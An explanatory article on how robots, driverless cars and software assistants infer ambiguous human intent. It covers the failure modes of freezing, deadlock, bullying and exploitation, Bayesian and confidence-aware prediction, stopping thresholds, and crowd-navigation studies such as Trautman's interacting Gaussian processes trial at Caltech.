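# How robots, vehicles and AI assistants act on ambiguous human intent without freezing or bullying

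## How people share space, and two ways a machine can fail at it

Delivery robots, driverless taxis and software assistants cannot directly observe a person's intent, meaning what the person is about to do or wants done. They have to infer it from cues such as position, speed, gaze, gestures or the wording of a request, and they often have to act before the intent is clear. Roboticists, traffic psychologists and sociologists have studied this problem largely in streets and crowds, where people and machines need the same few square metres and a mistake can injure someone.

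A pedestrian stands at an unmarked crossing, half turned to the road, as a driverless car approaches. She may want to cross, or she may be waiting for a friend. Her intent may well be conditional, meaning she will cross if the car slows and stay put if it does not. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) asked 153 people what they would do in front of a fully driverless car with no eHMI (external human-machine interface, a light, text or sound that tells people outside what the vehicle is doing). About 41% would wait for the car to stop before crossing, 22% would wait for it to slow, another 22% would cross once they were sure it had detected them, and fewer than 1% would cross at once. These are survey answers, not observed crossings, but if most people's plans depend on the car's next move, a car waiting to see what the pedestrian will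 do could find out by braking.

When a pedestrian wants to cross, a self-driving car can fail in two ways. It can stop but leave her unsure whether it has stopped for her, so neither moves. Or it can keep rolling as she steps out, so she has to jump back.

*Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes a video in which a driverless car failed in both ways within seconds of each other, on a residential street in the United States. A family of four stood at the kerb where there was no marked crossing. The car slowed, and the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them and stayed there for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving and they jumped back onto the pavement, while the person in the back seat called out an apology. The video comes from a study by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, who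 analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts riding in the cars. Because people chose what to upload, the footage can show how such encounters go wrong but not how often they do.

### Freezing, deadlock, bullying and exploitation

Four separate failures can produce these scenes. They have different causes, and a cure for one can make another worse.

| Failure | Definition | At the crossing |
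|---|---|---|
| Freezing | A machine stops or dithers because it judges every way forward unsafe, although a workable one exists | The pedestrian is waiting for a friend and has no wish to cross. The car stands still on an open road because she might step out. |
| Deadlock | Two or more parties each wait for the other, or keep making matching moves, so that none gets through | She waits for the car and the car waits for her. Then both start, and both stop again. |
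| Bullying | One party gets its way by leaving the other to bear the risk or cost unless they give in | She steps out, the car keeps its speed, and she has to jump back. |
| Exploitation | People take priority over a machine because they know it will always yield, that is, slow or stop so that they go first | She walks out in front of any driverless car, even when it has priority. |

The term "freezing" comes from robotics. Trautman and Kraus (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied robots moving through crowds and found that existing planning algorithms broke down once the surroundings became complex enough, because the planner then rated every forward path as unsafe. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, counts unnecessary manoeuvres as freezing, as well as stopping. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, explains how a robot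 can miss a path that exists. A planner that puts safety first draws an enlarged obstacle zone around each pedestrian, and together the zones block every route. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and Waymo robotaxis disrupted traffic. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but said that the scale of the outage created unusual conditions. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that engineers generally program such vehicles to stop when they are unsure.

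A robot can freeze on its own, but a deadlock takes at least two parties, each of which may be behaving sensibly given what the other is doing. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that self-driving cars at American four-way stops take a very long time to go, and sometimes start at the same time as another car and stop again. Deadlocks can also occur between self-driving cars alone. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a video from November 2024 in which two Waymo cars sat behind a delivery van while a third, trying to pass the van from the other direction, had stopped facing them. A count of collisions would miss these failures, so *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025), which simulates groups of robots, scores safety and efficiency separately.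 A run is safe if no robots collide and efficient if none gets stuck in a deadlock.

It can be hard to tell whether a car has bullied someone. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, tested Waymo's cars at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and recorded more than a dozen that drove past him, according to Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. He would take one step off the kerb, then stop to see what the car would do. Waymo replied that its cars weigh "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, and might not stop if the cars alongside do not yield either. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* gives both this reply and Fowler's answer that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. Waymo has a point about the cue, since a person who steps out and halts looks much like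 the half-turned pedestrian. But bullying, as defined here, depends on who carries the risk if the software's inference is wrong, rather than on what the software inferred, and Fowler carried that risk at the crosswalk.

People can also exploit a machine that always yields. In a video quoted in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*, Austin driver Riley Rojas explained that Waymo's cars usually wait longer at stop signs, so "even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first". *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) argues that once pedestrians learn that a vehicle always stops, they may push in front of it every time, and in a busy area it will make no progress. Similarly, in the game of chicken, a player who is certain to swerve always loses. Rojas's trick may already be less reliable, since Bindley (2025), in *Waymos Self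 Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes Waymo's cars as no longer polite at stop signs.

Writers use these words loosely. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles* calls a car that pedestrians keep cutting off a "freezing robot", although the car's predictions may be correct and it just never gets a gap. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* uses "bullying" for what people do to robotaxis, which is exploitation in the terms above. The difference matters because better prediction may free a frozen robot, but it won't help a car that already predicts correctly and is surrounded by people who know it will give way.

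### How people settle it now

Human drivers and pedestrians handle most of these encounters without much trouble, and researchers have tried to explain how. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) describes a space-sharing conflict as a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. An interaction occurs when the behaviour of at least two road users can be interpreted as influenced by the possibility of such a conflict. If a pedestrian waits for a car to pass and the driver neither changes speed nor visibly notices her, there is no interaction, because only the pedestrian has adapted.

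The definition deliberately relies on what an observer can infer, because road users themselves can only infer what others will do. A driver may see an obvious conflict with a pedestrian who is looking at her phone and doesn't know a car is coming. For each person, the conflict ends when they no longer think both are heading for the same spot, which can happen because someone changes course or because they get new information.

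Markkula and colleagues also separate two kinds of communication that earlier work had often blurred. Implicit communication is behaviour that affects a road user's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a signal or request, such as braking early to show that one will yield or turning one's head towards a pedestrian. Explicit communication, such as a wave, a horn, a flash of the headlights or a lit sign, signals or requests something without affecting the road user's own movement or perception. A driverless car has fewer ways to communicate implicitly than a human driver has. Its sensors do not usually turn visibly towards what they detect, so it has to communicate implicitly through its movement alone.

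The family's wave from the kerb was an explicit signal that the car should go and that they would wait. The car's full stop was an implicit signal that looked like yielding. The family eventually relied on it, but the car then moved, so they had received contradictory messages.

In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) studied how often pedestrians and drivers use signals such as waves and flashed headlights. They observed six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich in late 2017. None had traffic lights for the observed pedestrians, and drivers had priority at all but one, a zebra crossing in Munich. At each site, one observer watched a pedestrian and another watched the approaching driver, and afterwards they filled in a shared protocol of 99 possible events. They made 989 observations and discarded 288 in which pedestrian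 and vehicle did not interact, which left 701.

Explicit signals were rare. No vehicles honked, and two flashed their lights. Drivers gestured with a hand in about 4% of the cases where observers could record it, and pedestrians in about 6%. But 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. Vehicles' responses varied by site. At the zebra crossing, 73% slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At the five sites where drivers had priority, the share that slowed ranged from 0% to 30%, and the share that stopped from 0% to 21%.

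A third researcher questioned 144 of the pedestrians just after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, people reported using information from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, significantly more than information from the driver, and about half said they had used nothing from the driver. Munich showed no such difference, but only 14 people answered there. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a later experiment with a similar result. Kalantari and colleagues put 64 people in linked simulators at marked and unmarked crossings and found that the vehicle's movement had the most influence on pedestrians' decisions.

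Gestures may still matter where they are most needed, even if they turn up in only one crossing out of twenty. The roads that Lee and colleagues observed had a 50 km/h limit, and they expect more explicit communication at lower speeds, at short distances and in deadlocks. In those encounters, speed and distance have not settled who goes first. The observations also largely exclude eye contact. The team dropped it from the protocol after a pilot because observers could not tell with certainty when it had occurred, yet 27% of the pedestrians said they had used it to show that they meant to cross.

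Timing also matters in reading movement. Brown, who led the video study, told Stockholm University that human drivers notice another car edging forward or easing off slightly, read this as a signal and respond very quickly. Road users can make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests in this way (Brown, 2024, *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*). His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses in traffic, argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode" and that stopping to show uncertainty can create new problems. If people make room for the bus, it should take the opening promptly, because an offer lapses if nobody takes it up. This counts against the common assumption that a car can always stop first and work out the situation afterwards.

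The weight people give each cue also depends on where they learned to drive. Sheppard, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-cultural effects on drivers' use of explicit and implicit communicative cues*, showed 83 British and 100 Malaysian drivers two-second clips of a car or motorcycle approaching a junction. Each clip ended just before any turn began, and the drivers judged whether the vehicle would turn or go straight. The turn indicator was wrong in half the clips. The researchers scored accuracy as d′, which compares correct "turn" answers with false alarms and equals zero for guessing. When the indicator was right, the two groups scored similarly, with 2.71 for the British and 2.46 for the Malaysians. When it was wrong, the British fell to 0.62 and the Malaysians only to 1.79.

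The likely reason is that Malaysian motorcyclists reportedly signal only about 40% of the times they should, so drivers there have learned to read position, speed and lean instead. The result does not show that Malaysians are better judges in general, because the experiment deliberately made the indicator useless, which penalised anyone who trusted it. The participants were students with about two years' driving experience on average, and they judged vehicles, not pedestrians, from videos rather than while driving. Even so, the gap is large enough that findings from three European cities should not be taken to describe how people everywhere share a road. A car that relies on indicators as much as it should in Leeds would probably misjudge traffic in Malaysia.

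When the indicator misled them, drivers in both groups tended to answer "turn" too often, especially the British. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the drivers were choosing the safer mistake, because wrongly expecting a turn causes a moment's delay, while wrongly expecting a vehicle to go straight risks a collision.

A software assistant has to make a similar comparison when a request is unclear. If someone tells it to "clear my Friday", it can cancel the meetings and risk canceling the wrong ones, ask which meetings they mean and take up their time, or wait for another cue while Friday gets closer.

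## Inferring what a person is about to do

To compare the costs of two mistakes, a machine needs an estimate of how likely each one is. Roboticists usually get it from Bayesian inference, a procedure for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. At the crossing, the car's software starts with a list of intents the pedestrian might have, in the simplest case "cross" and "not cross". Each intent gets a prior, which is its probability before the software has taken account of this particular person. The prior might come from a count of how many people who stood at this spot went on to cross. For every cue, the software then needs two likelihoods: how probable the cue would be if she were about to cross, and how probable if she were not. Bayes' rule combines them:

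P(cross | cue) = P(cue | cross) × P(cross) / [P(cue | cross) × P(cross) + P(cue | not cross) × P(not cross)]

The result is the prior for the next cue. To predict where she will be in two seconds, the software works out her likely movements under each intent and weights them by how probable that intent is.

In an example with invented numbers, three in ten people at this spot cross, so the prior is 0.3. The pedestrian is facing the road, as are 60% of people about to cross and 40% of people who are not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she will cross is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. Then she steps forward. Half of the people about to cross do that, but only a tenth of the others do, so the probability rises to about 0.76.

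The step is stronger evidence because people who are crossing are five times as likely to take it as people who are not, but only one and a half times as likely to face the road. A very common cue can therefore be weak evidence. Most pedestrians look towards an approaching vehicle before they cross, but the strength of that cue also depends on how often people who don't want to cross look at passing cars.

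Multiplying likelihoods in this way assumes that the cues are independent once the intent is fixed, which they rarely are. People who step into a road have usually turned to face it first, so a car that scores the two cues separately counts some of the evidence twice and ends up too confident. The car can score a wave the same way, but a traffic officer's hand signal is an order and needs different treatment.

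### Which cues help

Real likelihoods have to come from data, but many researchers skip them and instead train a model that turns all the cues into one probability. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, did this with PSI, a collection of urban driving videos in which annotators judged whether a pedestrian meant to cross and explained their judgments in words. They sorted the cues into groups. "Attention" covered gaze, head direction and signs of hesitation, "position" covered where the pedestrian was relative to the kerb, the crosswalk and the car, and "situation" covered the surrounding traffic, including the speed of the nearest vehicle.

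On the first version of the dataset, with 110 videos, the full model reached an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of predicted crossers who actually crossed with the share of actual crossers the model identified, and a perfect score is 1. When the team removed one group of cues at a time, the score fell to 0.88 without attention, 0.86 without position, and 0.75 without situation.

These figures suggest that the traffic around a pedestrian matters far more than where she is looking, though the comparison isn't clean. The situation group also contained numerical encodings of text, apparently the annotators' explanations. An annotator who writes that a pedestrian is waiting for the cars to pass has nearly stated whether she will cross, so part of the drop to 0.75 may come from losing those hints, which a car on the road wouldn't have anyway. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian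 Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In two examples where its model correctly predicted a crossing, surroundings such as a crosswalk received about 75% and 80% of the attention weight, a rough indicator of which inputs a model uses.

Knowing a person's surroundings is much like having a better prior. People beside a crosswalk cross more often than people beside a bus stop, but a vehicle can't tell from the crosswalk alone which of two women standing there wants to cross and which is waiting for a friend.

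Ashayer and colleagues' model also did worse on the larger second version of PSI, which has 204 videos. Its F1 score was 0.78, and it missed about 19% of the pedestrians labelled as intending to cross. It gave a person who had paused near parked cars a crossing probability of 0.40 and flagged the case as uncertain. When the team let the model set aside the riskiest fifth of cases, its accuracy on the rest rose from 71% to 75%. A car can't set cases aside, because it has to decide how to act around every pedestrian.

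Gaze may be more useful at close range. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if a person walking near automated shuttles in virtual reality would cross or yield in the next second, based on two-second clips from that person's viewpoint. Without training on such clips, the models scored between 57% and 63%, while always answering "yield" would have scored 57%. Two models trained on the clips reached 78% and 79%, and one of them improved further when it was also given the walker's gaze and movement. The general-purpose models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the low untrained scores are weak evidence about the largest systems. The gaze data came from an eye tracker inside a headset, which gives a far better reading than a car could get from across the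 road.

### Predicting movement from goals

A robot in an unfamiliar room may have no recordings to learn from. Its designers can instead derive the likelihoods from a general model of how people choose. The noisily rational model assumes that people tend to take actions that serve their goals, but not always:

P(action) = exp(β × value) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the available actions

The value of an action is a score for how well it serves the person's goal. If the goal is to reach a doorway, the value of a step could be minus the length of the route it begins, so that shorter routes score higher. The number β sets how strongly value affects the person's choice. Suppose she can step straight towards the doorway or take a detour that scores one unit lower. If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 1, she goes straight 73% of the time, and if it is 10, she almost never takes the detour.

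The same formula supports inference and prediction. It gives the likelihood of each observed step under each possible goal, which is required for Bayes' rule. It also gives the chance of each next step from her present position, and repeating this calculation produces a map of where she may be at each moment.

A forecast like this goes badly wrong when a person acts for a reason the model leaves out. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot keep checking how well its model explains the person and trust its forecasts accordingly. β now measures how much confidence the model currently deserves, rather than how rational she is, and the robot infers it from her movements by applying Bayes' rule again.

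Suppose the software assigns equal probability to β = 10 and β = 0.05, and the person takes the detour. That step had a probability of about 1 in 22,000 if β = 10 and about 49% if β = 0.05, so it alone moves nearly all the belief to the low value. With β that low, every direction is about equally likely, so the forecast spreads out and the robot leaves her more room. If she goes back to walking predictably, β rises again and the forecast narrows.

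Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tested an earlier version of this method in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups and replayed each walk to a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. The quadcopter rejected any plan with a collision probability above 1%. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its goal sooner than robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked towards a goal missing from the robot's list, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster. When the robot's model was complete, all three did about equally well.

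The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the quadcopter. The method also assumes that people don't react. Fisac and colleagues defend this as cautious for small drones, since any cooperation from a person would only make a collision less likely.

Wider forecasts can cause a robot to freeze in a crowded room. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) sped up the calculation enough to update one person's forecast about 125 times a second, then sent a robot through a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people in it. The forecasts filled most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious. The team responded by ruling out sudden fast movement by anyone who appeared on camera to be standing still. This frees floor space, but the forecast no longer covers a person at the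 kerb who suddenly sets off. The team also saw some near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people not moving as the model assumed. They noticed that people often changed course because of the robot.

### From probability to braking

A car also needs a rule for acting on a probability. A simple one is to slow down if

p × C > d

where p is the probability that she will cross, C is the cost of a conflict if the car doesn't slow, and d is the cost of the delay if it does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a conflict is as bad as losing 100 seconds and that slowing costs 5 seconds. The car should then slow whenever p is above 5/100, or 0.05.

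The pedestrian's prior was 0.3, six times the threshold, before the car used any cues. To bring the probability below 0.05, the cues together would have to be about eight times as likely from someone who isn't going to cross as from someone who is. Turning her back to the road and sitting down on a bench might be enough, but standing still would not. The car therefore stops for almost anyone near the kerb. Ashayer and colleagues describe four cases from the second version of PSI. Their model gave crossing probabilities of 0.23 to a pedestrian half hidden by parked cars, 0.24 to one in a crowded scene, 0.40 to the one who had paused, and 0.78 to one already walking over a crosswalk. Under this rule, a car would slow for all four.

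A penalty of 100 seconds is not high for an event that might injure someone, and at 1,000 seconds the threshold drops to 0.5%. This caution comes from how the outcomes are weighted, so a more accurate model reduces it only if it can correctly give people who aren't crossing a probability close to zero. That depends on calibration, which F1 scores don't measure. In a well-calibrated model, about 2% of the pedestrians given a 2% chance of crossing do cross. On the second version of PSI, Ashayer and colleagues found an average gap of about 19 percentage points between predicted crossing probabilities and actual frequencies, even after a correction. The gap was only about 4 points when they scored the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose, and they attribute part of the difference to the uneven mix of crossers and non-crossers. Errors of 19 points are still too large for a threshold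 of 5%.

### Whether better prediction improves navigation

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested whether robots work better around people when they predict human movement more accurately. Pairs of participants built towers from coloured blocks at workstations around a 3.5-metre square while a robot travelled between the same workstations, so they constantly crossed paths. The analysis covers 80 people, half at the University of Michigan with a slim 24.5 kg robot and half in Toulouse with a bulky 227 kg one. Each pair did five trials in varied order. Across trials, the robot kept the same planner and changed only its method of predicting people's movements.

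| Prediction method | How it treats people | Average error, Michigan | Average error, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ignores them | – | – |
| Static | They stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | They keep their present speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | A neural network, trained on recorded pedestrians, forecasts everyone's movement | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
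| CoHAN | Plans paths for robot and people together, assuming that they cooperate | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The prediction error is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions over the next 4.8 seconds. At both sites, when the error was lower, people and the team as a whole reached fewer goals per second. The error was not significantly related to discomfort or to most measures of workload. The two most elaborate methods, which rely on joint prediction, also produced less teamwork per second than the robot that ignored people.

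The robot that ignored people was efficient partly because they could go round it. Participants reported more discomfort with it than with the robot using the Human Scene Transformer, and in Toulouse faster, more direct robot movement was generally associated with more discomfort. A robot that gains time because others keep out of its way is close to bullying, even at the study's top speed of 0.3 metres per second, but a productivity score alone would rank it first.

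Stratton and colleagues suggest that the error measure misleads because two forecasts can be wrong by the same distance but have very different consequences. If the robot underestimates someone's speed, it may try to pass in front of her and block her way. An equally large error in another direction might not matter. At a crossing point, who will get there first is usually more important than exactly where each person will stand.

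Their participants also cooperated less than the planners assumed. The researchers scored how much each party's movements helped to avoid a collision, with negative scores for movements that made it more direct. In Michigan the robot scored 0.03 and the people scored −0.04. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.18 and the people scored 0.02. CoHAN assumes that both sides share the effort equally, which may explain why its error was much larger in Michigan.

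The study shows that a developer can't choose a predictor for a tight space from its average error alone. It can't show that accuracy is useless, because it compared only five methods and they differed in more than accuracy. The control loop ran 50 times a second for the simple methods but only 8 times a second for CoHAN.

### When intent depends on the car

Much of a pedestrian's intent depends on what the car does, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Most people in the survey described earlier would wait for a driverless car to slow or stop before crossing.

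Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, had 51 people walk to a goal across a virtual shopping street without crossings or priority rules while one or two automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. People crossed ahead of the first shuttle in 261 of 266 trials (98%) when it braked for them, and in 82 of 271 (30%) when it kept its speed. Everyone had been told to reach the other side, so the difference came from the shuttle's behaviour, not from whether people wanted to cross. The participants were mostly university students, and a virtual shuttle can't hurt anyone, so the exact percentages may not hold on a real street.

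*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) reviews evidence that people take a low speed as a sign of yielding, especially when the car is near, and that braking mainly affects late decisions to cross. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its forecast of whether a pedestrian will cross. The crossing probability depends on the time gap (the seconds until the car would arrive at its present speed) and on how quickly that gap is changing. For a car 30 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second, with both factors weighted equally, the formulas give a chance of about 8% that the pedestrian sets off at that moment if the car holds its speed, and about 23% if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The team set the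 parameters from earlier studies and tested the planner only in simulation.

This changes what p means in the stopping rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3% of people at the kerb will cross whatever the car does, 27% will cross if it slows, and 70% don't want to cross. Then p is 0.03 if the car keeps its speed, which is below the threshold for stopping, and 0.30 if it slows. Software that uses 0.30 stops for everybody, including the 70% who don't want to cross. If it uses 0.03 instead, which is the correct figure for a car that doesn't slow, it drives past everyone who is waiting for a chance to cross. That would be bullying at a crosswalk where pedestrians have priority, and it happens because the rule includes the car's delay but not theirs.

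A car can learn more about whether a pedestrian intends to cross by slowing early than by holding its speed and watching for longer. Suppose a woman standing at the kerb either wants to cross once the car slows or is waiting for a friend. While the car holds its speed, she is about equally likely to stand there in both cases, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. If the car slows early, she will probably start to walk if she wants to cross and stay put if she is waiting for a friend.

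## Freezing and deadlock

A robot may freeze in a busy cafeteria while people cross the same floor without trouble. Trautman and Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010 and disputed the usual explanation for it.

### Why better forecasts are not enough

The usual explanation for freezing was that uncertainty builds up. A basic tracking program assumes that a person will keep her present speed and direction, give or take some random variation. Each step into the future adds variation, so the area where she might be grows until a new observation corrects it. When the program does this for everyone in a crowd, the areas merge and cover the floor. The robot tested by Lu and colleagues had this problem with no more than five people in the room.

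To reduce the forecast uncertainty that may cause freezing, some researchers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others, such as Du Toit and Burdick, limited the uncertainty directly. They reasoned that a robot that keeps replanning can treat its forecast of someone's position as if it were as precise as a fresh measurement. Both approaches help when the crowd is sparse enough to leave gaps.

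Trautman and Krause concluded that neither the individual forecasts nor their uncertainty had much to do with freezing. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the argument in full. He starts with a planner that works out an expected cost for each path the robot could take:

expected cost of a robot path = sum, over all the ways people might walk, of P(people walk that way) × cost of the robot path if they do

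The cost is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for hitting anyone. If the robot knows exactly how each person will walk, one set of paths has a probability of 1, the sum reduces to a single term, and the planner only has to find the lowest-cost route between the people. Each extra person takes up more of the floor, so that route gets longer, until every possible route runs into somebody.

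A planner that takes people's paths as given does best when it can predict those paths perfectly. If it has only probabilities, it must pick one path to suit many possible futures, so on average it can't do better than a planner that knows which future will happen. In a dense crowd, even perfect prediction doesn't let such a planner perform well enough, so better forecasts alone can't solve the problem.

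The simplest example of the problem is four people walking abreast towards a robot in a corridor four metres wide. Each person is half a metre wide and they are evenly spaced, which leaves five gaps of 40 centimetres. The robot is also half a metre wide, so it fits through none of them, however precisely it knows where everyone will walk. But the corridor has two metres of free width in total. If the two people on each side move up to 30 centimetres towards their nearest wall, the robot can pass down the middle with 25 centimetres to spare on each side. Forecasting each person's path separately leaves this out, because people will only move over if the robot comes towards them.

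People do make room in this way. Trautman's early tests used overhead video from a university building in Zurich, in which about six people walk up through a crowd of about ten coming down. He gave two planners the same start and destination as a person in the video and ran them on ten such crossings. In all ten, the planner that expected no cooperation took a longer path than the one that expected it. The people in a recording can't react to a robot, so the test showed only whether each planner would anticipate a gap that people had opened for someone else.

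Trautman and Krause argue that a robot in a dense crowd would get stuck even if it had no uncertainty. But uncertainty can freeze a robot even in a fairly empty room, as it did in Lu and colleagues' work.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

One way for a planner to account for people's reactions is to predict how everyone will move given the robot's path, assuming they will get out of its way. Trautman rejects this because the robot would plan as though it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious, likely to bully people, and possibly dangerous.

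He and Krause instead used joint prediction, in a method they called interacting Gaussian processes (IGP). A Gaussian process is here a probability distribution over whole paths. It gives a person's most likely path and how far she may stray from it at each moment. The software learns from recorded walks how smoothly people tend to move, and it updates each forecast as the person walks. The robot has a forecast of its own, which leads to its destination. IGP multiplies all these separate forecasts together, along with one extra term:

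P(all paths) = (1/Z) × ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × … × P(person n's path)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The extra term, ψ, penalises close approaches. It is the product of one factor for every pair of parties at every time step:

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two parties at that moment, h sets the safety margin, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Trautman set h to the closest distance at which pedestrians pass each other, and α between 0.9 and 0.99. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two parties are in the same spot, 0.40 when they are h apart, and 0.99 when they are 3h apart. The factor therefore removes nearly all the probability of paths that collide, while barely reducing that of paths that stay well clear of each other.

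The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination. It then observes everyone again and repeats the calculation. In the corridor, the penalty ψ nearly rules out the combination in which everyone walks straight on and the robot drives into them. If each person drifts slightly sideways instead, each person's path is a little less likely, but the penalty is much smaller, so this combination can be the most probable overall.

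The planner can't check every combination of paths. If each person can move in one of eight directions at each time step, five people have 8^50, or about 10^45, possible combinations over ten steps (Trautman and Patel, 2020, *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*). IGP instead draws random paths from the separate forecasts and uses ψ to score each combination drawn.

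Researchers disagree about what ψ should look like. In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) object that hand-written formulas based on proximity capture only simple interactions and fail in complex crowds. They propose learning the interaction from data. Trautman and Patel want fewer adjustable settings. They argue that a forecast already includes how far a person may deviate from her likely path, so a number such as h adds an assumption about her flexibility that is not based on anything she has done. They calculate the penalty from the forecasts alone, but concede that very little is known about the right form for it.

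### The Caltech dining hall trial

Trautman and colleagues tested the method in a dining hall at Caltech at lunchtime. The robot had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second and had to travel six metres through an area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, among five to thirty customers. It had a tablet for a face and wore a sun hat, because customers had hardly noticed a plainer version. Signs at the doors warned customers about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planner considered the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

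Over about three months, the team attempted some 800 runs and collected 488.

| Controller | How it treats people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | Forecasts each person separately, with several possible destinations, and expects no reaction to the robot | 126 | 63% |
| IGP | Joint prediction, with one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal IGP | Joint prediction, with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |
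| Reactive planner | Drives straight ahead and slows or stops if a collision looks likely | 80 | None, by design |
| Human teleoperators | Six people steer the robot remotely | 85 | None, by definition |

A run counted as unsafe if it ended in an emergency stop. An operator followed within a few metres and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. Trautman, who invented the method, was always the operator, so he also judged when it had failed.

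The non-cooperative planner was unsafe 3.3 times as often as multi-goal IGP and 2.25 times as often as basic IGP. The comparison with basic IGP is better evidence for the theory, because the non-cooperative planner had more detailed forecasts of individuals and still did worse. It often found no way through the crowd and froze, in the sense of making unnecessary manoeuvres. This made the robot slower and more dangerous, because it crept along the walls and its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting them.

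These ratios probably overstate the benefit, because the planners did not face equally dense crowds. About 46% of the non-cooperative planner's runs fell into the four densest groups on Trautman's chart, compared with 19% for multi-goal IGP. If multi-goal IGP had faced the non-cooperative planner's mix of crowds and kept its own failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, and the ratio would be about 2. The same adjustment for basic IGP gives about 1.5. These figures are rough because some of the groups contain only a handful of runs, but the cooperative planners still have lower rates of unsafe runs after the adjustment.

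Trautman and colleagues also report that multi-goal IGP performed comparably with human teleoperators at densities near one person per square metre, a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, but this is true of travel time and not of safety. The travel times count only the runs that the robot completed, and the chart pools all densities from 0.6 upwards. In the two densest groups, multi-goal IGP was unsafe in all five of its runs, and the non-cooperative planner in 15 of 16. The teleoperators got through, though they too found densities above 0.8 extremely difficult.

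The reactive planner is the clearest example of freezing. Ten times a second, it chose the highest speed that looked safe for the next half second. It needed no emergency stops, but when the crowd's average density was above 0.55 people per square metre, it could make no progress and waited for the room to empty. Trautman and colleagues note that people find a stationary robot hard to understand, because it might be switched off or waiting for them. The multi-goal robot kept turning on the spot while it looked for an opening, which at least showed that it was trying to go somewhere.

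### People who do not make room

A robot that counts on cooperation may drive at someone who hasn't seen it or doesn't want to move. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, writes that a robot is overcautious when it underestimates cooperation and too aggressive when it overestimates it. He blames both errors on planners that model people and the robot independently, but a joint model with the wrong expectations could make the same mistakes. Stratton and colleagues found that participants did less to avoid collisions than the planners assumed, which suggests that this is a real risk.

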